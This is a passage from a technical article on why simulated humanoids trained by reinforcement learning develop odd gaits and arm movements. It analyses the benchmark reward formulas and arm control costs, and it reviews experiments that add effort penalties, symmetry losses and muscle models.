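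The unusual gaits came from the slower seeds. This is some of the best evidence in the early literature that an odd gait can accompany worse training, as the local-optimum explanation predicts. If hopping and ordinary running were equally good solutions, there would be no obvious reason for hopping to appear on the slower seeds.

This evidence is still incomplete. Mania and colleagues distinguish between seeds that eventually reach a high return and those that get stuck, but they don't say which kind produced the hopping. A humanoid might hop for a while and later learn to run. They also say their experiment shows how prevalent the different gaits are, but they give no counts, so 2 or 20 of the 100 seeds could have produced hopping. The result is also better evidence about odd leg movements than about arms that barely affect the score, because hopping leaves one leg unused, while raising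 an arm may waste almost nothing.

A linear policy with no hidden layers, memory or internal clock still produced several very different gaits. Odd movement therefore does not require a complicated neural network, and can arise from the reward, the body and the search method even with a simple policy.

### SAC has scores but hardly any descriptions

SAC is designed to keep its actions random. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested it on Humanoid-v1 and on a humanoid with 21 motor commands from the research package rllab. SAC learned both, considerably faster than PPO, while an older algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), made no progress on either. The paper plots the returns as curves without listing the humanoid scores in the text, and it does not describe how the humanoids moved.

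"Soft Actor-Critic" (Haarnoja et al., 2018) found that randomness in the policy made training more consistent. It compared five runs of SAC on the rllab humanoid with five runs of a similar algorithm that learned a deterministic policy and did not reward entropy. Returns were similar across the SAC runs but varied widely across the deterministic ones. The SAC humanoids may still have moved differently from one another, since similar returns do not imply similar gaits.

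In theory, a policy that spreads its probability among equally good actions could sometimes raise the arms and sometimes lower them. But the practical version of SAC draws its actions from a single bell curve, so in any given position it has one preferred action with noise around it. It cannot choose randomly between a strong upward torque and a strong downward one.

Too little randomness can also hurt learning. When Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied the reward by a large factor on the Ant benchmark, which uses a four-legged body, entropy counted for less and the policy quickly became almost deterministic. It learned fast at first and then got stuck in poor local optima. With a very small factor, the policy stayed nearly random and failed to exploit the reward. If the humanoid behaves similarly, changing only the overall scale of the rewards could lead to different gaits.

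The later SAC paper removes most of this tuning. Haarnoja and colleagues set a minimum average entropy, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on entropy during training to meet it. If the motors' noise is independent, the entropy of the bell curves is

$$H=\sum_j \log s_j+\text{constant}$$

where $s_j$ is the spread of motor $j$'s commands. Only the total has to reach the target. The cheapest way to get there is to keep the important leg commands precise and let less important motors, probably including those in the arms, vary more. Again this is an inference from the formula, and Haarnoja and colleagues do not report the spread for each joint.

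Haarnoja and colleagues describe SAC's movement most informatively on a real robot, the Minitaur, which has four legs and eight motors and learned to walk in about two hours. The reward favoured forward speed and penalised sudden angular accelerations. They also had to penalise steep forward or backward tilting and stretching the front legs underneath the body, because these were the most common failures that forced someone to reset the robot by hand. Bad posture on the robot took up the researchers' time, so they noticed it and accounted for it in the reward, whereas they could ignore posture on the simulated humanoid as long as the score went up.

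### Different bodies with the same name

Comparing the algorithms is also difficult because the word "humanoid" covers several different bodies.

| Researchers | Algorithm | Body | Runs | Gait descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | TRPO (2015) | Biped with 10 motors | 9 | "Complex gaits", with frames and video |
| Schulman and colleagues | PPO (2017) | Roboschool humanoid | Not stated | Frames of running and turning |
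| Salimans and colleagues | ES (2017) | Gym Humanoid | 7, for the timing test | Sideways, backwards |
| Mania and colleagues | ARS (2018) | Gym Humanoid | 100 | One-legged hopping, backwards, swirling |
| Haarnoja and colleagues | SAC (2018) | Gym Humanoid and rllab humanoid | 5 per algorithm | None |

The two papers that describe sideways, backward or hopping gaits both add noise to the weights and use the same benchmark. This fits the idea that weight noise produces more varied gaits. But one of them also has by far the most runs, and 100 runs will produce more strange gaits than five. Salimans and colleagues also had a reason to mention unusual gaits, because they were trying to show that evolution strategies explore well. Haarnoja and colleagues were writing about speed and stability and did not have that reason, so the empty SAC cell in the table doesn't mean that SAC humanoids looked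 normal.

Scores on one humanoid body can't be compared directly with scores on another. Mania and colleagues left SAC out of their humanoid comparison in March 2018 because its published results then covered only the rllab version. The SAC researchers had told them that the Gym version was harder for SAC because of how that version represents the body's state. The later version of the SAC paper includes results for both humanoids. Even on the same body, the gaits of ARS and SAC come from different training rewards, because ARS trained without the survival bonus.

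Mania and colleagues warn more generally that researchers can tune an algorithm's settings on one simulated task until it looks good there, and that one algorithm may beat another only because it exploits a peculiarity of the simulator. They recommend separate tasks for tuning and testing, and many more seeds. For gaits, the seeds matter most, because if one training run in ten produces a hopping humanoid, there is a 59% chance that five runs will produce none.

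### Does the training noise remain in the gait?

Exploration noise that remains after training may also link the algorithm to the gait. When Schulman and colleagues trained the Roboschool humanoids, they reduced the standard deviation of the actions on a fixed schedule from about 0.50 to 0.20, so the policy still had a fair amount of noise at the end of training. SAC is designed to keep its noise during training, but Haarnoja and colleagues switched it off when they evaluated SAC and PPO.

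*Humanoid Control*, an informal set of lab notes from 2022, connects noise and odd movement more directly. The researcher trained a humanoid to imitate recorded human movement while keeping its head at a target height. It stayed standing, but its walk was "very idiosyncratic, almost like a caveman", with the shoulders rocking back and forth. When trained to get up from the floor, a humanoid bent its arms behind its back and moved its legs in extremely acrobatic ways. The action noise fell only slowly during training, and the researcher suspected that this "huge amount of noise" caused the strange motion, but noted that the humanoid might need it to explore. The researcher suggested reducing the noise on a schedule, as Schulman and colleagues had done.

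These notes are weak evidence about the benchmark, because the humanoid had a different task and learned partly from human recordings, and the notes don't include a repeat of the experiment with less noise. The noise could also cause the rocking in two ways, and replaying the trained policy without noise would show which. If random commands are shaking the shoulders directly, the rocking should mostly stop. If it continues, the policy has learned it, perhaps as a way to stay upright while the noise pushed the humanoid around. Reducing the noise at the end of training would then be too late, and the humanoid would need more training with less noise to have a chance of unlearning the rocking.

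## What the reward formulas charge for moving the arms

A humanoid may run with its arms in the air because the reward formula barely penalizes it. This is easy to check, since the weights in the best-known formulas are published. Unless a hand hits something, the arms directly affect the reward only through the control cost, a penalty on squared motor commands. The largest possible penalty for moving the arms therefore depends on how many motors drive them, how large a command each motor accepts, and the weight on the control cost.

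### The Humanoid benchmark

For the current version, Humanoid-v5, the Farama Foundation gives the reward at each step as

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v_x - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2 - c$$

The 5 is the survival bonus, $v_x$ is forward speed in metres per second, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the 17 squared motor commands. The contact cost $c$ is $5\times10^{-7}$ times the sum of the squared contact forces, up to a limit.

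Each command lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and six motors drive the arms. If all six run at full command, the cost per step is

$$0.1 \times 6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.096$$

Driving all six arm motors at full strength lowers the reward by 0.096 per step. This is less than 2% of the survival bonus, and running 0.077 m/s faster would make up for it. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty could reach 96 points, about as much as a motionless humanoid would lose by falling 0.3 seconds before the end. Ordinary arm movements are penalized much less because the formula squares the motor commands. Driving all six motors at half strength lowers the reward by only 0.024 per step.

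The penalty for moving the arms depends heavily on the command limit. An older edition of the Farama Foundation's documentation gives the overall range of actions as −1 to 1, although its table lists a limit of 0.4 for individual motors. If commands really reached 1, the arm penalty could be 0.6 per step, which is 12% of the survival bonus and equal to the reward for moving forward at 0.48 m/s. A researcher who rescales the commands without adjusting the penalty's weight can therefore make the arm penalty about six times as large.

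These figures cover only the direct penalty for arm commands. Arms have mass, so swinging them also moves the trunk, and the return may depend a lot on what they do even though the penalty is small. A swing with a command penalty of 0.01 could cause or prevent a fall that loses thousands of points.

### Converting returns into speeds

The same formula shows how fast a humanoid with a given return was moving. If it stays up for all 1,000 steps and earns a return $R$, its average speed is

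$$\bar v = \frac{R/1000 - 5 + p}{1.25}$$

where $p$ is the average penalty per step. With all 17 motors at full command the control cost is 0.272, so without contact costs $p$ lies between 0 and 0.272.

Mania and colleagues counted a return of 6,000 as successful locomotion. That is only about 1,000 more than a humanoid gets for standing still, and it requires a speed of 0.8 to 1.0 m/s, a slow walk. Their best policy, with a return of 11,600, must have averaged 5.3 to 5.5 m/s, a fast run that would cover about 80 metres in the 15-second episode. A humanoid that has "solved" the benchmark at 6,000 may therefore never have run, and more than 80% of its return comes from staying up.

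This conversion assumes that the older version used the same weights, which it probably did. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the older weights as 5 for survival, 0.1 for control and only 0.25 for speed, but the lower speed weight probably reflects a difference in units. Each action lasts five simulator steps. If the older code divided the distance covered in all five steps by the duration of one, it overstated the speed fivefold, and a weight of 0.25 had the same effect as 1.25. The best return, 11,600, supports this explanation, because reaching it with a true weight of 0.25 would require a speed of at least 26 m/s, more than twice that of any human sprinter.

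The 2018 table also lists a contact weight ten times the current one, which does not affect the arm calculation. The Farama Foundation notes that a slight change to the robot model made earlier and later training results incomparable, so comparisons between versions are only approximate.

Learning to walk is risky under this reward. Walking at 0.8 m/s earns about 6 points per step, compared with 5 for standing, so a humanoid that tries it and falls before step 833 earns less than if it had stood still for the whole episode.

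*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports an experiment on this trade-off, using a two-legged walker and survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. The researchers scored the trained policies without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. A bonus of 1 worked by far the best. With too small a bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with too large a bonus it stood still. Although the bonus is a constant that does not depend on posture, its size affected which poor behaviour the walker got stuck in.

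### DeepMind's formula and its speed cap

Heess and colleagues gave their humanoid the reward

$$r=\min(v_x,v_{\max})-0.005(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05y^2-0.02\lVert u\rVert^2+0.02$$

Here $v_x$ is speed along the track, $v_y$ is speed across it, $y$ is the distance from the centre line, and $u$ contains the 21 motor commands. The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 m/s, and the final 0.02 is the survival bonus. The $v_y$ term penalises drifting across the track but does not penalise facing the wrong way.

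Below the 4 m/s cap, each extra metre per second adds almost one point. Above it, the first term stops growing while the penalty in the second keeps increasing, so the two speed terms together give 3.92 points at 4 m/s but 3.875 at 5 m/s. The best speed is therefore exactly 4 m/s. Once the humanoid can run that fast, arm movements that would make it faster add no reward, but those that prevent stumbles or reduce the work of the legs still do. The cap matters less where hurdles and gaps keep the humanoid below 4 m/s.

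Calculating the arm cost requires two assumptions about the 2017 body. DeepMind's *humanoid.xml*, a later model file that also has 21 motors, assigns six of them to the arms and limits every command to between −1 and 1. If the 2017 humanoid was the same, full arm commands cost

$$0.02 \times 6 \times 1^2 = 0.12$$

per step. This is equivalent to about 0.12 m/s, or 3% of the speed reward at 4 m/s. With the benchmark's limit of 0.4, the cost would be only 0.019.

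The comparison with the survival bonus is quite different here. DeepMind's bonus is so small that the penalty for full arm commands is six times as large. Standing still for 1,000 steps would earn at most 20 points, and the penalty would cancel those if the motors averaged more than about 22% of full command. DeepMind's humanoid has to stay up mainly because it can't earn points for speed after a fall. The equivalent speed is therefore a better measure of the arm penalty than the percentage of the survival bonus.

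The formulas for DeepMind's other two bodies also help to put the arm cost in proportion. Those bodies had posture terms, unlike the humanoid, and Heess and colleagues give their rewards as

$$r_{\text{walker}} = 10v_x + 0.5n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h<0.3] - 0.1\lVert u\rVert^2$$

$$r_{\text{quadruped}} = v_x + 0.05n_z - 0.01\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The quantity $n_z$ is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down. $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

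For either body, turning completely upside down reduces the reward through the $n_z$ term by the equivalent of only 0.1 m/s, about the same as the humanoid's maximum arm penalty. The upright terms can therefore explain why the walker and quadruped moved less oddly only if penalties this small can shape a gait, in which case the humanoid's arm penalty should have had some effect too. The walker's penalty for letting its torso drop within 0.3 metres of its feet is equivalent to 1 m/s, but it applies only when the body has almost collapsed.

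### Squared commands are not energy

The simulator multiplies each command by a fixed number, the motor's gear, to get the torque. In DeepMind's later model, the gear is 20 at the shoulder, 40 at the elbow, 80 at the knee and 120 for the hip motor that swings the leg forward and back. The difference between arms and legs is even larger in the benchmark's body. OpenAI's *Humanoid V1*, a page of notes on the benchmark, lists gears of 25 for the arm joints and 100 to 300 for the waist, hips and knees.

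A full command therefore incurs the same penalty at the shoulder as at the hip, even though the hip motor in DeepMind's model produces six times the torque. For the same torque, the shoulder needs a command six times as large as the hip's, which incurs 36 times the penalty. So the formulas do not favour using the arms. The total penalty for the arms is low because they have few motors, each motor's command is limited, and the penalty has a small weight.

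According to its documentation, mjlab, a library for training robots, uses a squared-torque term to penalise energy-intensive actions and has separate penalties for joint velocity and acceleration. But the squared command can be a poor measure of mechanical work. Suppose the shoulder motor in DeepMind's model receives a quarter of its full command, which produces 5 newton-metres of torque. The motor does no mechanical work if the arm stays still, but delivers 5 × 4 = 20 watts if the arm swings in the direction of the torque at 4 radians per second. The control cost under DeepMind's 2017 formula would be 0.00125 in both cases.

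A muscle uses metabolic energy even when it holds an arm still, so in this respect squared torque is closer to muscular effort than mechanical work is. But the energy a muscle uses also depends on its length, how fast it shortens or lengthens, and whether the opposing muscle is tense at the same time, and the formulas include none of these. They also don't account for earlier effort, so holding an arm overhead incurs the same penalty at step 1,000 as at step 1.

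### Squared commands are not a posture penalty either

The control cost can be lower for the stranger of two postures. Holding an arm steady straight overhead takes little torque, because its weight acts almost directly through the shoulder. Holding it steady straight out to the side takes much more, so the control cost is higher. An arm that hangs down also needs little torque, so the control cost differs little between hanging the arm and raising it fully.

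The body's neutral position is not very humanlike. Adding up the arm coordinates in DeepMind's model file shows that, when every joint angle is zero, each hand is 36 centimetres in front of its shoulder and at the same height. Weak springs in the shoulders pull the arms back towards this pose. The benchmark starts each episode with all joint angles close to zero, so if its arms have the same geometry, the humanoid starts with its hands up in front of it. The hands could then stay raised simply because the humanoid never learned to lower them.

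### Formulas that restrict posture more

The DeepMind Control Suite, the 2018 set of benchmark tasks, multiplies the parts of its humanoid reward instead of adding them. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, part of a robot-simulation package, includes an adapted version, which amounts to

$$r=\left(1-\frac{1}{5n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^2\right)\times S\times U\times \min\left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{target}}},\,1\right)$$

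where $n$ is the number of motors and $v$ is horizontal speed in any direction. The target speed is 1 m/s for walking and 10 m/s for running. $S$ is 1 when the head is at least 1.4 metres high and drops below that height. $U$ is 1 when the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical and falls to 0 when it is upside down.

The humanoid has 21 motors, six of them in the arms, and full arm commands reduce the reward by at most 5.7%. At a running speed of 5 m/s, this is equivalent to losing about 0.3 m/s. The formula restricts the trunk more than the benchmark does, since leaning over by 45 degrees reduces the reward by about 10% even if the head stays high enough. It does not penalize twisting around the vertical axis or the position of the hands.

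| Reward formula | Maximum direct arm cost per step | Equivalent speed | Assumed command limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-v5 | 0.096 points | 0.077 m/s | 0.4 |
| DeepMind's 2017 humanoid | 0.12 points | About 0.12 m/s | 1 |
| Control Suite running, as adapted by ManiSkill | 5.7% of the reward | About 0.3 m/s at a speed of 5 m/s | 1 |

Later designers have both removed terms from the formula and added them. ManiSkill's own running task drops the posture terms and uses the benchmark's weights for survival, speed and control, each divided by ten. The formula in MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, documentation for another simulation package, instead adds five gait terms as multipliers, for the heading of the torso and head, the direction and tilt of the pelvis, and the height of the feet. These should discourage running sideways, but none concerns the arms.

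Roboschool, the set of tasks in which PPO's humanoid chased targets, has a reward term that could affect arm posture. The comparison in *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* lists a penalty of 0.2 for joints at the limits of their range and a weight of 1 on speed. If the penalty applies to each joint separately, holding all three joints of an arm at their limits would reduce the reward as much as slowing down by 0.6 m/s. That is a much stronger reason to move the arm than the control cost in either of the simpler formulas, though it applies only when joints are at their limits.

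### Five candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that the reward barely depends on how the arms move. If so, runs with flailing arms should score about the same as ordinary runs, and forcing the arms into an ordinary swing should barely change the score. A modest extra penalty on arm movement should also calm the arms without slowing the run. The arithmetic supports the first step of this explanation, that the direct penalty for moving the arms is small, but it can't show that the arms have no effect on speed or falls.

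Indifference also does not easily explain vigorous movement. If the arms did nothing useful, the best arm command would be zero, and even a small control cost should slowly push training towards it. The arms would then hang or swing loosely instead of pumping. If a humanoid still pumps its arms after long training, there must be another reason, though it may only be that the control cost was too small to learn from next to the much larger changes in reward caused by falls. Researchers could test this by removing the control cost, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends for early prototypes with new robots. If the arms flail no more than before, the control cost had very little effect.

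The arms may instead help the humanoid balance. If so, freezing them in a trained policy should cause more falls, and their movements should be synchronized with the steps. The reward arithmetic can't establish whether this happens, but a little help would be enough to offset the penalty. For the benchmark humanoid with a return of 11,600, full arm commands throughout an episode subtract 96 points, while a fall halfway through loses about 5,800. The arm movement therefore breaks even if it prevents one such fall in every 60 episodes. With a common discount factor of 0.99, it would have to prevent a fall in about one episode in 12. Under DeepMind's formula, without discounting, the figure is about one in 16 for a humanoid running at the cap.

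Freezing the arms after training is an imperfect test of whether running requires moving them. A policy that learned to run with moving arms may fall over when they are frozen, even if another policy could have learned to run just as well with its arms still. A fair comparison would also train new humanoids with fixed arms from the start.

If training settles in a local optimum, odd runs should score worse than the best ordinary ones, and more exploration or a better starting posture should improve both the look of the gait and its score. On the benchmark, wasted arm commands can directly account for at most 96 points of difference between two full-length episodes. If a flailing humanoid scores 800 points less than an ordinary one, most of the gap must come from lower speed, falls or other penalties. The arms could still cause these indirectly by throwing the body off balance, but a bad stride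 could do the same.

Fourth, exploration noise may shape the motion. As with the caveman-like walk in the 2022 lab notes, replaying the policy without noise would show whether the noise is shaking the arms directly or the policy has learned the movement. The reward does little to discourage noisy arms. On the benchmark, random commands with a standard deviation of 0.1 in all six arm motors reduce the reward by an average of 0.006 per step, about as much as a 0.005 m/s drop in forward speed.

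SAC actively favors noisy arm commands because it also rewards randomness. Suppose the arms have no effect on speed or balance. Doubling the standard deviation of their commands from 0.05 to 0.1 adds 0.0045 to the control cost, but adds $6\ln 2$, or about 4.2, to the entropy. The extra randomness therefore increases SAC's objective whenever the entropy weight $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.001. This predicts noisy arms during SAC training, but not a steady overhead posture.

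The last explanation is that the simulated body has no muscles and feels no fatigue or pain. A person running with an arm overhead would soon want to lower it, but the humanoid has no reason to. Also, the benchmark's robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic compared with actual robots, according to the Farama Foundation. If the lack of muscles, fatigue and pain matters, adding realistic muscles or a penalty that grows with sustained effort should bring the arms down, even without a reward term for style. The reward formulas leave out fatigue, but that doesn't show that adding it would produce a human arm swing, because the humanoid might let its arms dangle instead.

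## Experiments that add effort, symmetry or muscles

The control cost on the Humanoid benchmark is too small to restrict the arms much. Several groups have increased the penalty on effort, pushed the left and right sides of the body to follow the same rules, or replaced the motors with simulated muscles. None of them gave the policy recorded human movement to imitate, so any improvement in the gait came from the reward, the body or the training procedure.

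These experiments provide much better evidence about legs than about arms. Most of the measurements cover leg joints or leg torques, and two of the muscle-driven studies use bodies without arms.

### A reward with expensive effort

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) objected that simulated runners moved far more energetically than animals do, and moved asymmetrically even when their left and right sides were identical. Most researchers already penalised effort, but they kept the penalty's weight low for fear of disrupting the main task, so it barely restrained the motors. Yu and colleagues wanted to use a much higher weight and still get a policy that walked.

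They used PPO to train a humanoid, a simplified biped that is mostly legs, a four-legged body and a six-legged one. The humanoid is 1.75 metres tall, weighs 76.6 kg and has 29 degrees of freedom. For walking at 1.5 m/s, its reward at each step was

$$r = 6 - 3\,|\bar v-\hat v| - 3\,|y| - \big(|\phi_x|+1.5\,|\phi_y|+|\phi_z|\big) - 0.3\,\lVert a\rVert$$

The 6 is the survival bonus, $\bar v$ is the average forward speed over the last two seconds, and $\hat v$ is the target speed. The distance $y$ measures sideways drift, the three angles $\phi$ give the orientation of the torso or head, and $a$ contains the motor commands.

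The trained humanoid's commands had an average size of 6.2, so it lost about 1.9 points per step to the effort penalty. That is 31% of the survival bonus, or as much as it would lose by missing the target speed by 0.62 m/s. On the benchmark, the penalty for running all 17 motors at full command is only about 5% of the bonus. The penalty here is also not squared, so it stays relatively large for small commands.

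Yu and colleagues call their approach minimalist, but its reward includes posture terms. If the angles are in radians, turning the torso fully sideways lowers the reward by 1.6 to 2.4 points per step, whereas the benchmark would not penalise it. So if these humanoids never run sideways, we can't attribute that to the effort penalty.

### How effort can teach a body to stand still

A heavy effort penalty is risky early in training because the biped can get reward by standing still. When the target is walking at 1 m/s, its reward per step is a survival bonus of 4, minus 3 for each metre per second below that speed, minus 0.4 times the size of its commands. Standing still therefore earns about 1 point per step.

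Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clumsy first attempt at stepping reaches 0.3 m/s and needs commands larger by 3. It gains 0.9 points for speed and loses 1.2 for effort, so it scores worse than standing even if the biped stays up, and in practice the biped will often fall. The finished walk earns about 3.2 points per step, but small improvements from standing don't lead to it. With an effort weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the clumsy attempt loses only 0.3 points for effort and scores better than standing.

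Yu and colleagues found that with the full effort penalty and no physical assistance, PPO typically produced policies that stood still or fell slowly. When they cut the weight of the effort penalty to 0.1 for the biped, it walked without falling, but jerkily and with about three times the effort of their best walker.

A biped does better by falling when its reward per step turns negative. For running at 5 m/s, the survival bonus is 7 points per step, but a motionless biped loses 15 for missing the target speed, so each further step on its feet lowers the return. The target speed rises gradually at the start of each episode, so standing still earns a positive reward until the target passes about 2.3 m/s. After that, a biped that hasn't learned to run does better by falling over. Yu and colleagues do not match the two failures to particular speeds, so this is only an inference from their reward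 weights.

### Physical help that fades away

The solution is to support the body with outside forces while it learns to walk. A virtual spring at the pelvis pulls the body back to the centre line, and a second force pushes it forward towards the target speed. When these forces are at full strength, the body gets most of the speed reward without exerting effort for it, so the policy only has to learn to step without pitching forwards or backwards.

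Within an episode, the help weakens by 25% every three seconds. Once the policy stays up for at least six seconds and earns 70% of the return it had with full help, the whole schedule moves to a weaker level. Return is included because a policy could stay up just by standing still. The last stage of training uses no help.

Yu and colleagues also tried some kinds of help that didn't work. They placed the body between two walls and slowly moved the walls apart. The body learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell over. A virtual treadmill failed even at its easiest setting, perhaps because matching the speed of a moving floor is about as hard as walking.

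### The symmetry loss

The other addition compares what the policy does in a pose with what it does in the mirror image of that pose:

$$L_{\text{sym}}(\theta)=\sum_i \big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i)-\Psi_a\big(\pi_\theta(\Psi_o(s_i))\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the average motor command in state $s_i$, $\Psi_o$ swaps left and right in the state, and $\Psi_a$ swaps them in the commands. If the policy raises the left arm in some pose, it should raise the right arm in the mirrored pose. Any difference adds to the loss, which training minimises together with the PPO objective:

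$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+4\,L_{\text{sym}}(\theta)$$

A clinical measure of symmetry would need a whole stride, so the feedback would arrive late, and early policies don't produce regular strides. The symmetry loss needs only a single pose. It is separate from the reward because it depends directly on the network's weights, while policy-gradient methods assume that the weights affect the reward only by changing which movements occur.

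The formula allows some odd postures. Running with both arms overhead satisfies it perfectly. A one-armed pump could satisfy it too, if the policy pumped the left arm in one set of poses and the right arm in their mirror images. But the formula discourages the policy from learning unrelated movements for the two arms, which PPO's noisy credit assignment might otherwise allow.

It also allows useful asymmetry. When Yu and colleagues put a 10 kg object in the humanoid's right hand, the left side moved more vigorously to compensate.

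### What each part contributed

To compare the results, Yu and colleagues measured the average size of the motor commands and the asymmetry of the legs:

$$SI = \frac{2\,|X_L-X_R|}{X_L+X_R}$$

$X_L$ and $X_R$ are the average torques in the left and right legs. A value of zero means the averages are equal, and 0.5 means they differ by half their mean. The results cover only policies that successfully walked or ran.

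| Task | Training | Effort | Leg asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walking | Assistance and symmetry loss | 2.01 | 0.015 |
| Biped walking | Assistance only | 2.98 | 0.113 |
| Biped walking | Neither, with a low effort weight | 5.96 | 0.042 |
| Biped running | Assistance and symmetry loss | 5.57 | 0.003 |
| Biped running | Assistance only | 6.05 | 0.498 |
| Humanoid walking | Assistance and symmetry loss | 6.20 | 0.008 |
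| Humanoid walking | Assistance only | 7.84 | 0.069 |
| Humanoid running | Assistance and symmetry loss | 17.10 | 0.014 |
| Humanoid running | Assistance only | 18.56 | 0.039 |

Training without the assistance usually produced no gait that could be measured. When the symmetry loss was removed, the gait was less symmetric and took noticeably longer to learn, especially in running. The symmetry loss also reduced effort, by 21% for the walking humanoid, even though the weight on effort stayed the same.

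Leg asymmetry is a limited measure of naturalness because it ignores the arms and because two legs can use equal average torque and still move badly. For example, the jerky biped with the low effort weight scores better on it than the biped with assistance alone.

The evidence on the arms is only descriptive. Yu and colleagues report that the humanoid mostly relaxed its arms when walking and actively swung them when running, which they say counteracted the angular momentum (roughly, the twisting motion) of the legs. This fits the idea that arms help at speed. But the effort weight was 0.15 for running and 0.3 for walking, so the swing may have appeared partly because effort was penalized less. Nobody froze the arms or trained both speeds with the same weight.

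### Human strength limits, and arms that vary with the seed

An ordinary simulated motor has constant torque limits, such as 200 newton-metres in either direction. The strength of a human joint depends on its angle and speed, and on neighbouring joints, because some muscles cross more than one joint.

Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, gave a motor-driven humanoid these limits without simulating its muscles during training. They took a detailed muscle model of the legs and generated a million random combinations of joint angles, speeds and torques. For each one they calculated the smallest correction that would make the torque possible for a person:

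$$R=\arg\min_{\Delta\tau}\lVert\Delta\tau\rVert \quad\text{such that muscles can produce } \tau-\Delta\tau$$

A neural network learned to predict $R$, and the simulator subtracted it from the policy's torques. A second network learned the least muscle effort $E$ that could produce a given torque:

$$E=\min_{0\le a_j\le 1}\sum_j f_j\,a_j \quad\text{such that the muscles produce } \tau$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of muscle $j$ and $f_j$ its strength. The sum makes large muscles more expensive to use.

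In a jumping test with constant torque limits, a two-dimensional body reached 1.6 metres by bending its knees and ankles very deeply. At one point its knee used 163 newton-metres in a posture where the learned limits allowed about 102. With the learned limits, the body reached 1.26 metres, almost the same as the 1.27 metres of a body with simulated muscles. The simulator calculated the mechanics correctly in each case, but the constant limits made the body too strong in postures where people are weak.

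Jiang and colleagues then trained a three-dimensional humanoid, building on Yu and colleagues' reward and code. With constant torque limits, it walked with rapid ankle movements and turned a lot around its vertical axis. The learned limits kept its leg torques within human range, and adding the muscle-effort function gave it longer, slower strides and reduced the turning. When trained to run, the humanoid hopped fast under constant limits at every effort weight they tried, but it ran under the learned limits. The effort function made almost no difference at running speed.

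They judged most of this from video, though they also compared torques with human data. The hip and ankle torque curves looked similar to human ones, but the knee lacked the large extension torque that people use early in a stride. The effort weight still mattered. If it was too high, none of the methods learned to walk, and if it was low, the result could be hopping.

The improvements applied only to the legs. The arms kept ordinary motors with constant limits, and the muscle-effort function covered only the hips, knees and ankles. Jiang and colleagues noticed that arm motion generally varied with the random seed. They reason that the arms are light and have little effect on the body's overall dynamics, so a reward that doesn't specify a gait leaves their motion free to vary.

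This is direct evidence for indifference, meaning that arm movement had little effect on the return. With the same settings, the legs walked but the arms moved differently from seed to seed. If arm movement had mattered much to the return, training should have pushed the seeds towards similar arm movements. Neither the improved legs nor, apparently, the symmetry loss in the code they built on was enough to determine how the arms moved.

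Jiang and colleagues made this remark about walking, though, and they don't report how many seeds they used or the returns for the different arm styles. Yu and colleagues saw active arm swing in running with a humanoid that had the same number of segments and degrees of freedom. The two observations are compatible if the arms hardly matter at walking speed and matter more when running at 5 m/s. DeepMind's orange figure was a runner, so the remark about walking explains its arm movements less well than it might seem to.

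### Muscles and an effort weight that adapts

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, replaced the leg motors with muscles altogether. They tested four bodies, from a flat model with 18 muscles to three-dimensional ones with 80 and 90. None has controllable arms. The reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

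The speed reward $r_{\text{vel}}$ reaches its maximum of 1 at 1.2 m/s, close to the most efficient human walking speed. The effort penalty is the sum of each muscle's activity cubed, plus smaller terms for jerky signals and for the number of active muscles. Doubling a muscle's activity therefore multiplies its cubed term by eight. The "pain" penalty covers torque that forces a joint past its limit and ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. DeepMind's humanoid lacked such a penalty, as the MetaFilter commenter noticed when they mentioned knee pain. Without the pain penalty, the bodies saved muscle effort by locking their knees backwards and resting on the joint.

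Like Yu and colleagues, the researchers found that an effort weight suitable for a trained walker made learning collapse at the start. The journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a large initial effort penalty teaches the policy to keep its muscles almost inactive before it has found any movement that earns more reward.

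Instead of holding the body up, they made the effort weight $\alpha$ depend on performance. It starts at zero, and after each episode the program updates a running average of the speed reward:

- If the average has stayed above a threshold for some time, $\alpha$ increases by a small amount.
- If it has only recently passed the threshold, future changes become 10% smaller.
- If it is below the threshold, $\alpha$ decreases.

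The effort penalty therefore becomes heavy quickly for a simple body. With the complex bodies, performance collapses repeatedly until the changes in $\alpha$ are small enough for the policy to adapt.

Schumacher and colleagues measured naturalness as the share of a stride in which the average hip, knee and ankle angles lie within one standard deviation of human data. The flat model scored 67%, the 22-muscle model 73%, the 90-muscle model 50% and the 80-muscle model 43%. These scores are for the best policy, chosen from ten seeds and many points in training, so a typical run probably looked worse. But the measure is strict, so a fairly natural gait can score badly if its angles are slightly shifted.

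Low effort did not guarantee a natural gait. An older kind of controller, built from simple reflexes, matched the human data 68% of the time on the flat model while using three times as much muscle activity as the learned policy. The 80-muscle body had the worst match of the four, though its muscle activity was as low as that of any other.

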